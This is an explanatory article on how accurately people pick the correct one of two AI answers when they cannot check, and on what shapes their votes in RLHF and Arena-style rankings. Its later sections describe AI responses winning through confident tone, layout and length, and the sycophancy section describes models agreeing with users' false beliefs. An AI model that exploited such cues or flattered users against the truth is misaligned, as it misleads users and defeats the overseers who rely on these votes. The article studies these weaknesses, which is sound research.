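# How reliable are people's choices between two AI answers when they cannot check which is correct?

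## What is a person being asked when shown two AI answers?

Companies that build AI chatbots ask very large numbers of people to compare answers. In each pairwise comparison, a person reads two responses to the same prompt and reports which is better. Developers use these reports to rank models and to train new ones through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which moves a model towards the responses that people would probably prefer.

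For many prompts the better response is a matter of opinion, but for many others one response is correct, and a person who doesn't know which has to vote anyway or find a way to abstain. Votes on both kinds of prompt are usually counted together.

### From the vote to the trained model

Suppose a coat costs 119 euros, including 19% value added tax, and a user asks an AI how much of the price is tax. The user gets two responses. Response A divides 119 by 1.19 to get a pre-tax price of 100 euros, so the tax is 19 euros. Response B takes 19% of 119 and gives 22.61 euros. Response A is right, because the shop adds the tax to the pre-tax price. But Response B's arithmetic is correct, so anyone who checks 19% of 119 on a calculator will also get 22.61.

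The voter might be a volunteer. On Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models and votes. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. The votes feed a public leaderboard, and according to Arena's *How It Works*, some of the visitors' feedback also goes to model developers.

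The voter might instead be a paid annotator. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five independent judgements on each pair from a pool of more than 6,400 annotators. Those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree. They could search the internet but could not use AI tools, and they had to justify each choice in a sentence or two.

The developer stores each vote as a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, and uses many such records to train a reward model. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual reward model as a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for each response. In the last stage, the chatbot writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot towards higher scores. No person looks at these new responses.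 If the voters preferred 22.61 euros, the chatbot learns that preference indirectly, through the reward model's scores.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled this loop up to modern deep learning, though their voters watched video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and contractors typically took three to five seconds to compare a pair. The method was meant for tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it. It works well for a backflip, since anyone can see whether the robot has landed one, but much less well for the coat, where a voter who doesn't know the rule can't tell which response is correct however long they look.

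### The formula that turns votes into scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and σ turns the difference between them into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. Suppose the reward model scores Response A at 2 and Response B at 1. The difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73% of votes will go to A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters.

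Training compares the prediction with the person's actual vote. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to that vote. It is about 0.31 if the person chose A and about 1.31 if the person chose B. The algorithm changes the scores to reduce the total penalty. If it could fit this one pair freely, the predicted share of votes would match the real share, so 73 votes out of 100 for A would produce a gap of about 1 between the scores.

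This asks a good deal of the voters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions:

- A person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- A single number captures everything that matters about a response.
- Only the difference between two scores affects the vote.
- Votes are independent of each other, and it makes no difference who casts them.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) sets out a more psychological reading. In this reading, each voter has a hidden value for each response, random noise disturbs both values at the moment of judging, and the voter picks the response whose value comes out larger. It implies that people often pick the response they value less when the two are close in value, and almost never when they are far apart.

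Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula even for video clips. They assumed a 10% chance that a person responds at random, reasoning that human error never falls to zero, however obvious the comparison. With that correction, the prediction for the coat drops from 73% to about 71%, and no prediction can exceed 95%. Voters also depart from the formula in other ways. Some prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that when annotators want different things, pairwise votes alone cannot recover their different preferences.

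None of this measures correctness. If 73 out of 100 voters choose the wrong response, 22.61 euros, the reward model scores it about one point higher than the correct one, and that result fits the formula perfectly.

### Matters of taste and matters of fact

Lambert's *Lecture 8* describes preferences as what developers turn to when there is no right answer, such as which poem is better or which tone is kinder. The chip company NVIDIA gives similar advice in *Arena*, about its own voting tool (which shares a name with the Arena website). It recommends human votes for subjective qualities and an automatic measure wherever the truth is known and can be measured.

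In practice the two kinds of question arrive mixed together, and a single overall ranking covers both. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025. They found 2,773 mathematical prompts with a definite answer and 1,158 prompts about political or historical disputes, such as whether Israel or Palestine is right, on which reasonable people disagree because their values differ.

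Taste also affects how people judge answers to factual questions. A voter who knows that the tax is 19 euros may still care whether the explanation is short or long. The usual question, "which is better?", leaves the voter to decide how much weight to give truth and presentation.

Some votes may not express any preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes such votes from those that carry a strong signal and those that carry a partial one. The Arena data probably contain many votes with no preference behind them. Over 1,000 prompts were bare greetings such as "hi there", and users picked a winner in 79% of these cases, even though the two replies often hardly differed.

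### Four situations on a factual question

Once a question does have a right answer, a voter can be in one of four positions. With the coat they look like this:

- One response is right. One gives 19 euros and the other 22.61. This is a discriminating pair, and it is the only case in which naming a winner can be right or wrong as a matter of fact.
- Both responses are right. Both give 19 euros, one in a single line and the other with a table. A vote for either can only be about style.
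- Both responses are wrong. One gives 22.61 euros, and the other divides 119 by 19 and gives 6.26. A voter might reasonably choose 22.61 as the nearer miss, but the record then holds a wrong answer as the chosen one. As Lambert points out, the chosen response is only better than the alternative on the screen.
- The voter has no way to tell. The voter doesn't know whether the tax applies to the price before or after it is added. The pair may contain one right answer, two or none.

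Jung and colleagues give a rough idea of how often each kind of pair occurs. They had two AI models grade the responses to the mathematical prompts and kept the 2,143 cases where both graders agreed. Both responses were right in 67% of these cases, exactly one was right in 23%, and neither was right in about 10%. In most cases, therefore, a vote could not measure correctness, though users still named a winner in 56% of the pairs where both responses were right. When only one response was right, users sometimes chose the wrong one, including on questions about taxes and discount rates.

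The data don't show how many of those users had no way to tell, because Arena has no button for saying so. But the share presumably rises as models improve, because they answer more questions beyond most people's knowledge. Most people cannot judge those answers, and eventually even specialists struggle to.

Theoretical physics has arguably reached that point. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. The experts who contributed the problems also supplied the gold labels, the answers treated as correct. The researchers initially marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but on closer examination they found that the subtle errors were in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these, all of Astra's disputed answers were judged right, and its final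 score was 49 out of 50.

This doesn't seem to be an isolated case. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) audited 98 questions from a well-known expert-written exam on which the model's answers had been marked wrong. The audit traced 86 of these rejections to errors in the exam, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. The experts who wrote the exam had time, specialist training and a written solution, none of which a visitor to a voting website has.

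### What the voter is allowed to answer

The interface decides which of these situations a person can report. Developers and researchers use roughly the following options:

- Forced choice. The voter must name one response as better. Meta's account of its chatbot, *Llama 2* (2023), describes a forced choice followed by a question about strength, where the weakest label was "negligibly better/unsure". An annotator with no idea about the tax would still have had to pick a response.
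- Graded preference. The voter says how much better the winner is. Wang and colleagues used six grades, from "much better" on one side to "much better" on the other, with no middle. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) Meta used four strengths and trained only on the top two, discarding pairs that annotators found similar.
- Tie. The voter reports that the responses are equally good or equally bad. Christiano and colleagues counted "equally good" as half a vote for each side.
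- Both bad. Arena offers this, and Wang and colleagues had a version of it, "neither response is valid". They threw out every pair for which even one annotator chose it.
- Unsure, or "don't know". The voter reports being unable to tell which response is better. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as impossible to compare, and left those comparisons out of the training data.
- Skip. NVIDIA lets annotators pass over a pair altogether. Arena gets a similar effect informally: LMArena told its users that there was no pressure to vote if they were unsure.

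A person who calls a tie is judging the two responses to be equally good, which is different from not knowing which is better. Many designs don't separate the two. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Chatbot Arena* that the site offered its "tie" and "both are bad" buttons for people who were unsure. So a tie in the coat example could come from an accountant who saw that both responses reached 19 euros, or from someone who gave up. Those two buttons made up 27.5% of the votes that Jung and colleagues studied, and it is impossible to tell from a vote alone which kind of voter cast it.

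The designs for AI judges described in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) also lack a "don't know" option. They offer two options, three (adding a tie) or four (splitting the tie into "both good" and "both bad"). In datasets of human choices, even an option for indifference is uncommon, according to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), because such an answer seems to carry no useful information about the two responses.

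### Consistent votes and correct votes

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) makes the standard distinction between reliability, which is whether a measurement can be repeated, and validity, which is whether it is correct. A vote is reliable if the same person would choose that response again, or if other people would choose it too. On a factual question, a vote is valid if it goes to the correct answer.

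Reliability is easier to measure because nobody needs to know the correct answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called a response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". These were questions of personal preference, so some of the inconsistency may reflect real changes of mind.

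Agreement between people also tends to look moderate. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs and reached 0.47 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers had left out a sixth annotator who agreed less with the rest. In 63% of the disagreements, one person called a tie and another named a winner. When two people both named a winner, they mostly named the same one.

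Wang and colleagues report a much higher score of 0.89 on a related measure, but only after filtering their data. They kept the three judgements on each pair that agreed best, then dropped the pairs where even those three were far apart. Their score describes the cleaned dataset and is weaker evidence of how far people agree when they first see a pair.

Even high agreement would not show that voters are usually right. Suppose a voter judges a set of discriminating pairs twice, with the same chance p of being right each time, and the two attempts are independent. The chance of the same vote twice is p² + (1 − p)². If that comes to 68%, p is either 80% or 20%, so we cannot tell from consistency alone whether the voter is usually right or usually wrong. The same is true of groups. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) notes that people who label text can agree consistently on the wrong thing.

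The effect of mistakes on a trained model therefore depends on which kind of response they favour. Random errors favour neither kind and cancel out over many votes, whereas systematic errors favour the same kind across people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical example of systematic error, in which an annotator rewards a wrong answer for its confident tone.

Suppose 100 people vote on the coat and 40 of them know the tax rule. If the other 60 guess at random, about 30 of them choose the right response, so 19 euros wins by 70 votes to 30 and its Bradley–Terry score is about 0.85 higher. If those 60 all take 19% of the label price because it seems natural, 22.61 euros wins by 60 to 40 and the right response scores about 0.4 lower. Adding another thousand voters of the same kind would make the estimate of that gap more precise, but the wrong response would still win.

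## How often do people pick the correct answer?

Guessing at random picks the right response in half of all discriminating pairs, so 50% is the baseline for voters' accuracy. Voters who score 60% are ten percentage points better than chance. A score below 50% would mean that voters were drawn to the wrong responses, as they were to the wrong answer of 22.61 euros when taking 19% of the label price seemed natural.

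### How ties change the score

The baseline is only this simple when everyone has to name a winner. Most studies let people call a tie, and the researchers then have to decide how to count it. A small check in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) illustrates how much depends on that decision. Annotators compared answers from two versions of an AI assistant, with background material for each question on the screen. They called a tie in 39 of 96 comparisons. When they named a winner, they agreed with an AI judge's correctness score 41 times and disagreed 16 times. There are three ways to turn this into a percentage:

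- Leave ties out. The annotators were right in 41 of 57 cases, or 72%. A guesser would get 50%.
- Count a tie as half right. They scored 60.5 out of 96, or 63%. A guesser would again get 50%.
- Count a tie as a miss. They were right in 41 of 96 cases, or 43%. A guesser who called just as many ties would get about 30%.

The same votes can give either 43% or 72%, and both are better than chance. The sample is small (the 95% confidence interval for the 72% runs from 59% to 82%). The annotators also had background material to check the answers against, so the result is weak evidence about people without such material.

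### Mathematics questions on Arena

The most direct measurement of votes on a public site comes from the mathematical prompts that Jung and colleagues took from Arena. About 490 of their 2,143 graded pairs were discriminating, and users picked the correct response in 74% of those. The margin of error is about four points either way, so users clearly did better than chance.

Jung and colleagues don't specify whether the 74% counts ties as misses. If it excludes ties, users chose the wrong response in 26% of decisive votes. If it counts ties as misses, users who named a winner were right more than 74% of the time. For example, if one vote in ten was a tie, users were right in 74 of every 90 decisive votes, or 82%.

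Most of the decisive votes in this sample weren't about correctness at all. About 800 of them came from pairs in which both responses were right. The discriminating pairs produced about 365 votes for a right response and at most 130 for a wrong one. A developer who trained on these votes would therefore get, for each vote for a wrong response over a right one, about three votes the other way and six that could only reflect something like style or length. (The pairs with two wrong responses would add some more votes that cannot favour a right one.)

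The gold labels came from two AI models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, whose mistakes could raise or lower the measured accuracy. Mistakes unrelated to the votes pull the figure towards 50%. If the graders had swapped right and wrong in 10% of the discriminating pairs, users who were actually right 80% of the time would appear to be right 74% of the time. But if a wrong derivation convinces both graders and the user, the analysis counts the user's vote as correct, which raises the figure. The 74% also excludes the 630 prompts on which the graders disagreed. Those were presumably harder than average for users too, so users might well score lower on the full set.

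Even with perfect grading, 74% would not be the accuracy of people who cannot check, because Arena's users write their own prompts and often already know the answer. For example, the question of how many r's are in "strawberry", a popular way to test chatbots, appears 205 times in the full dataset. Other users can work out the answer themselves, or check a solution by substituting it into the equation. Voting is also voluntary, so people who can't tell which answer is correct may leave without voting.

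Suppose that users who know the answer always vote for it. The overall 74% then fits very different levels of accuracy among everyone else:

- If 30% of users know the answer, the others are right 63% of the time.
- If 48% know it, the others are right 50% of the time, which is chance.
- If 60% know it, the others are right only 35% of the time, so the wrong response attracts them.

Arena doesn't record who knew the answer, so its votes are consistent with all three.

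### Factual accuracy beyond mathematics

Mathematics is a small part of what people ask on Arena. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) compares votes with factual accuracy across all topics, using about 128,000 English-language comparisons from mid-2024 and from April to July 2025. An AI judge scored every response from 0 to 10 for accuracy, ignoring style and length. A score of 10 means every checkable claim is correct, 6 or 7 allows a minor error, and 0 or 1 means the response is fundamentally wrong.

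The two responses' accuracy scores differed in 67,321 of the comparisons that ended in a win or a tie. The higher-scoring response won 58% of these. In about half of the 67,321 comparisons, the scores fell in different bands (0–3, 4–6 and 7–10), and the higher-scoring response won 64% of those.

Both figures are well below 74%, partly because Fradkin and colleagues counted a tie as half a win for each side, which pulls the result towards 50%. Ties made up about 20% of votes, excluding "both bad" votes. If the share was the same in these comparisons, the more accurate response won about 60% and 67% of the votes that picked a winner.

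The judge's own errors also lower the two figures. A second AI judge scored a sample of the responses, and when neither judge tied two responses, both ranked them in the same order 84% of the time, or 91% when comparing bands. If we take the second judge's order as correct and assume that the first judge's errors were unrelated to the votes, the two figures rise further, to about 65% and 71%. These corrections are rough, but they suggest that much of the gap to 74% is measurement error.

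The size of the factual error matters a great deal. Fradkin and colleagues estimated how a user with average tastes would choose between two responses that differed only in accuracy:

- A response that scores 10 beats one that scores 7 only 57% of the time.
- A response that scores 7 beats one that scores 3 73% of the time.
- A response that scores 0 almost never wins, though few responses scored that low.

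Voters mostly reject responses that are badly wrong and accept those with smaller errors. One response with a middling score of 5 included the claim that China's college entrance exam usually falls on the last weekend of June, then listed the dates for two recent years as 7 and 8 June. A careful reader could notice this contradiction without knowing anything about the exam, but many small errors contain no such clue.

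The researchers also estimated that 16% of users give no weight to accuracy. They inferred this from the spread of votes, assuming that nobody prefers inaccuracy. Without that assumption, a model in which 10% of users mildly prefer less accurate responses fits the votes equally well. The 16% could also include users who care about accuracy but can't detect errors, since they would vote the same way as users who don't care.

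There is some evidence that people care whether AI answers are true. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of them. The researchers then fact-checked a random sample of 50 conversations that participants in the same project had held with AI models. Most were about things like recipes, travel tips or moral questions. Only 12 responses contained factual claims, and nine of those 12 had at least one error.

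In two cases, the user chose the answer with the most errors. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale don't report how often users had a more accurate option, so we can't calculate an error rate. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author, which helps explain such votes. The researchers allowed themselves up to 30 minutes to verify each claim, far longer than most users would spend. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. Another asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the accurate replies as propaganda, so users don't always vote for a correct answer even when they see one.

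### Programmers who could test the answers

Votes on a public site don't show what the voters knew or how hard they tried. Researchers can control more of this in a study. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024), 18 software developers compared pairs of short programs, and the researchers knew which program in each pair was better. In 660 pairs, one program was correct and the other had failed a set of tests. Other pairs differed in speed or security. Three developers judged each pair, and the researchers used the majority view, giving half a point for a tie.

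The published scores combine two things, namely how often the developers settled on a winner and how often that winner was right. The paper gives enough detail to separate them:

| Difference between the programs | Score, with ties as half | Pairs with no clear winner | Accuracy when there was a winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | about 19% | about 93% |
| Speed | 74.9% | about 11% | about 78% |
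| Security | 59.7% | 73.9% | about 87% |

The developers rarely guessed about security, although their score looks close to what guessing would produce. They called most of the pairs equally secure. When they did pick one answer as more secure, they were usually right, but they did so for only about 54 pairs. In one respect they did worse on speed, because they picked a faster answer for nearly every pair and were wrong in more than a fifth of those cases.

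The highest figure here, 93% for correctness, was obtained under unusually good conditions. The developers could run the programs and spent an average of 6.8 minutes on each correctness pair. The researchers had removed the comments from the code, because a confident comment can make faulty code sound right. Taking the majority of three people's choices also helps. If three people are each right 75% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority is right about 84% of the time, ignoring ties. A single developer's accuracy was probably noticeably lower than the figures in the table.

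The design also has a flaw, because humans wrote all the correct programs and AI models wrote all the faulty ones. A developer who could recognise AI-written code might have picked the right program without finding the bug.

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), a study from ChatGPT's first year, gave programmers full written answers instead of bare code. It paired ChatGPT's answers with human answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Twelve people with programming experience, mostly students, each had 20 minutes and got through about five questions. They could run code and search the web, but not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. All of them tested code from at least one answer.

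Participants preferred the human answer 65% of the time and ChatGPT's 35% of the time. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were wrong. But ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions (63%) incorrectly, so people who ignored correctness would also have picked mostly wrong answers when they chose ChatGPT's.

We estimate that participants chose correctly roughly 57% of the time when only one of the two answers was correct. The study collected 56 pairs of ratings. If these were spread evenly over the questions, about 35 of them compared a wrong ChatGPT answer with a human answer, which we assume was correct. Participants preferred the wrong answer in about 15 of those 35. With so few people, the estimate could easily be off by ten points or more, but it is much closer to chance than to 93%.

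The participants also rated each answer separately, and they identified 61% of the wrong answers as wrong. To judge whether 61% is good, we would also need to know how often they called a right answer wrong. Comparing it with 50% is not enough, because someone who called every answer wrong would identify 100% of the wrong ones.

Half of the twelve participants blamed their missed errors on a lack of expertise, and seven mentioned how logical and readable ChatGPT's explanations were. Yet the study found no significant relationship between missing an error and familiarity with the topic, though a sample of twelve is too small to rule one out.

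### Plans that people preferred and plans that helped

People can also misjudge a response that contains no error when they have to predict whether it will work for them. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* with 126 people and 300 mathematics and trivia questions. For each question, AI models wrote two plans, each listing steps that would lead to the answer without giving it away. Each person picked the plan they expected to help more, or called a tie. The system then gave them one of the two plans at random, and they tried to solve the question with it, using a calculator for mathematics and a web search for trivia.

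The researchers called a plan helpful if people who used it tended to answer quickly and correctly on the first try, after adjusting for each person's skill. The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the mathematics questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions, with ties counted as half. Neither figure is clearly different from chance.

People may still have some ability to tell good plans from bad ones. Many of the pairs contained two workable plans, and each plan had only about seven attempts on average. When two plans are nearly as good as each other, which one looks more helpful after seven attempts depends on luck, which no judge could predict. This noise pushes the result towards 50% even if people have some real insight.

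But Balepur and colleagues also ran a comparison that avoids this problem. The system assigned plans at random, so the researchers could compare how people did with the plan they had picked to how they did with the plan they had rejected. Accuracy and speed were about the same in both cases. If people had been good at choosing what would help them, they should have done better with the plan they picked.

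Some failures were nearly impossible to foresee by comparing the plans on the screen. One trivia question asked which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a New Zealand team. Users preferred a plan that looked this up in a single search to one that used two smaller searches. When one user followed the single-search plan, the search tool returned an irrelevant page, while everyone who followed the other plan got the answer. The developers with the faulty programs were in a better position because they could run the code before voting.

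### Where the figures agree and where they conflict

In every study where researchers could tell which response was more accurate, people chose it more often than chance. The Arena figures range from 58% to 74%, depending on the questions and how ties are treated. The results of Jung and colleagues and Fradkin and colleagues probably differ because a wrong final answer to a mathematics problem is easier to notice than a minor error in a long explanation. A difference between voters is less likely to explain the gap, because the 2025 votes in both studies come from the same public dataset. Because of this overlap, the two results also shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

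The two programming studies are harder to reconcile. Developers were right about 93% of the time in one, and programmers about 57% of the time in the other, though both groups could run code. The developers had more time per pair, and their choices were combined by majority vote. They also judged short programs that either worked or didn't. The answers in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* mixed code with explanation, and running the code doesn't reveal errors in the explanation. This suggests that being able to test the part that is wrong matters more than general competence in the subject, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

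Even when the average is above 50%, most users could still prefer the wrong response on some questions. Each prompt on Arena gets a single vote, so 74% could mean either that about three quarters of users would choose correctly on every prompt, or that everyone would be right on 74% of the prompts and wrong on the rest. The errors would be random in the first case and systematic in the second. To tell the cases apart, several people have to judge the same pair, as they did in the study by Balepur and colleagues. On one mathematics question in that study, every user preferred a neatly structured plan that led to a wrong answer over a correct plan that ended with a redundant instruction to round the result.

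## What do people go by when they cannot check?

A voter who doesn't know the tax rule can still see that one response is longer, better laid out or more confidently worded than the other. These are surface cues, features that anyone can notice without knowing the answer.

Researchers have measured the influence of surface cues through experiments and correlational studies. In an experiment, they change a cue and record how people's judgements change. In a correlational study, they analyse existing votes to find which features winning responses tend to have. Correlational studies can use far more votes, but if correct responses also tend to be longer, researchers can't tell from these votes whether people chose a response for its length or because it was correct.

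### What people read before they vote

Some people don't read everything on the screen. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 annotators compared 1,000 pairs of responses, with three people judging each pair. The researchers blurred all the text except where the annotator held the mouse pointer, so they could record which words each person uncovered and for how long.

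Annotators rarely skipped the opening of a response, but they skipped more as it went on. They skipped about 22 words of the response they rejected and 16 of the one they chose. Many people seem to decide partway through, so on a factual question they may miss a mistake near the end.

Annotators reread something in 54% of the comparisons. They reread the response they chose in 38% of comparisons and the one they rejected in 25%. Of those who reread anything, 74% returned to their chosen response last. De Langis and colleagues suggest that people may be confirming that their choice is good instead of looking for faults in the other response.

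Annotators who reread were more likely to agree with each other, while those who went back and forth between the two responses were less likely to agree. Reading a larger share of the words made no clear difference to agreement. The pairs had no gold labels, so annotators who agreed may have made the same mistake. Annotators had to uncover the text with a mouse, which is slower than normal reading and may have encouraged them to skip.

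### A confident tone

The clearest experiment on tone comes from Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They gave AI models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively, "as if you are very knowledgeable", or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Crowdworkers then marked which responses contained factual errors. The researchers checked a sample themselves, about 60 responses in each style. Leaving out responses that refused to answer, the results were:

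| Style of the response | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the style where the researchers found the most. The cautious responses had fewer errors partly because they tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' sample is small, and the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is only seven or eight responses, so it could be partly due to luck. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much less likely to be due to luck.

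The crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60 pence per pair, so most probably didn't look up much. A confident tone may therefore work partly by making people feel they don't need to check.

Hosking and colleagues also varied the complexity of the language, from words suitable for a child to an expert's technical terms. Crowdworkers reported errors at nearly the same rate in simple responses (5.1%) and complex ones (4.4%), although the researchers found somewhat more errors in the simple responses (25.0% against 18.6%).

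General impressions also affect how people judge facts. To check that crowdworkers were paying attention, the researchers sometimes showed them a response to a different question. The crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, even though they had been told to judge the facts regardless of the question. Since a poor impression seems to make people report errors that aren't there, they could plausibly also miss real errors when a response makes a good impression.

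A separate group of people scored each response for overall quality. More assertive responses scored higher, with a correlation of 0.68. This part of the study is correlational, so good responses may simply sound more assertive. Factual errors lowered the quality score much less than a refusal to answer did.

### Hedging

People may avoid answers that express doubt without preferring answers that express certainty. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four public collections of preference data for expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure", and of certainty, such as "I'm certain". Annotators chose texts that expressed doubt 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts that expressed certainty. But they chose plain texts 9% more often than texts that expressed certainty.

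These are correlations, and a hedged text may lose because its content is worse. But Zhou and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps explain the pattern. They asked 25 people about obscure capital cities and showed them only the opening words of an AI's answer. Each person decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. People relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time when it expressed certainty, and about as often when it began with a plain "The answer is". When it hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

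People seem to hear a plain statement as confident, so an AI gains little by saying it is certain. This is consistent with the effect of the authoritative style, because that experiment changed the style of the whole response and measured which errors people noticed, whereas Zhou and colleagues looked for particular phrases.

### Layout, length and vocabulary

The most detailed recent evidence on presentation comes from Compar:IA, a French government website that works much like Arena. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 decisive votes on responses from 116 models. They extended the Bradley–Terry model with a term for presentation:

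P(A wins) = σ(r_A − r_B + γ·d)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two AI models that wrote the responses, d is the difference between the responses in some feature, such as the amount of bold text, and γ is the weight of that feature. If strong models also use more bold text, leaving out their scores would make the bold text appear to be the reason they win.

The effects are fairly small. When two models are equally strong, a response with one standard deviation more bold text, which is a typical difference, wins about 53% of the time. A typical difference in the variety of vocabulary gives about 54%. Both figures account for the other features the researchers measured, including length, headings and readability. Lists made no clear difference once the other features were accounted for.

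Longer responses also won more often, about 52% of the time for a typical difference in length, again accounting for the other features. In the half of the data with shorter responses, a typical difference gave the longer one about a 59% chance of winning, compared with about 51.5% in the half with longer responses. Hosking and colleagues similarly found that people preferred longer responses until they became repetitive.

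Bold text mattered less when people had talked to the models for longer. With a typical difference in bold text, the answer with more of it had about a 54% chance of being chosen after a single prompt and 51% after several. Perhaps people pay less attention to layout once they have seen how a model handles follow-up questions. But users decide whether to continue a conversation, so those who vote later may be different people with different questions.

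These features tend to occur together in a response. Their effects then add up, and it is hard to say how much each contributes. Zilinskas and colleagues found that the effect of bold text was about twice as large when they considered it alone as when they considered it with the other features.

### Citations

A citation looks like evidence even to someone who never opens the source. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) studied researchers' votes on AI responses to scientific questions. The voters could open the sources, so they were in a better position than most chatbot users to check the responses.

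The larger dataset, SciArena, contains 12,249 comparisons. Voters chose responses that spread their citations over more sources slightly more often, by 1.8 percentage points for a typical difference in spread, but chose responses with more citations in total less often, by 3.5 points. Repeated citations of the same few papers may have put them off.

In the smaller dataset, ResearchQA, the corresponding figures were a gain of 11.7 points and a loss of 6.5. Longer responses also gained 21.4 points, whereas length had no clear effect in SciArena. But ResearchQA has only 169 comparisons, between the same two models. If one of those models writes longer responses and cites more sources, we can't tell whether voters liked these features or something else about that model. SciArena covers 23 models, and the analysis accounts for differences between them, so its smaller estimates are probably more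 reliable.

The ResearchQA voters also penalised citation mismatches, such as a "[7]" in the text with no seventh entry in the reference list. A response lost 10.1 points for a typical difference in the number of mismatches. Anyone can spot a mismatch without knowing the subject, and it is sensible to be suspicious of one because the source may not exist.

### Agreement with the user

Some responses appeal to users by telling them they are right. Researchers call this sycophancy when the AI seeks approval at the expense of something more important, such as the truth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people resist a persuasive falsehood.

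The researchers collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each, an AI model wrote 4,096 persuasive defences, and the researchers kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The model also wrote a response that corrected the misconception and explained why it was wrong. Five crowdworkers, who were told not to look anything up, compared each pair, which gave 1,330 comparisons.

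People usually preferred the correction to the persuasive falsehood, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. Sharma and colleagues don't state an overall percentage for people, but they give figures for a reward model that Anthropic used to train its chatbot Claude 2. The model scored the falsehood higher than a bare "I don't think that's right" 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the model still scored the falsehood higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

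Some of the hardest items are debatable, including the claim that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease. If a few of the "misconceptions" are partly true, people were more accurate on the hard items than their scores suggest. But the crowdworkers were judging answers to somebody else's belief, and people may find it harder to reject an answer that supports their own beliefs. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which users rated sycophantic responses higher in quality and trusted sycophantic models more.

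Sharma and colleagues also examined 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's training data. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response won, though no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Truthful responses were also more likely to win.

A later, larger study at Meta complicates this result. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) points out that agreeing with users is often correct, because users are often right. The researchers had an AI model grade the responses in three datasets for how far they agreed with the user and whether that agreement was appropriate. The response that agreed more with the user won more often, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data and 8.6 in Arena's, but by only 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries.

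According to the published figures, when exactly one of the two responses wrongly agreed with the user, people chose it 58% of the time in Anthropic's data, 55% in Arena's and 50% in Community Alignment. Arena's voters were much better at rejecting a wrong contradiction. When exactly one response firmly disputed something the user had got right, they chose it only 26% of the time.

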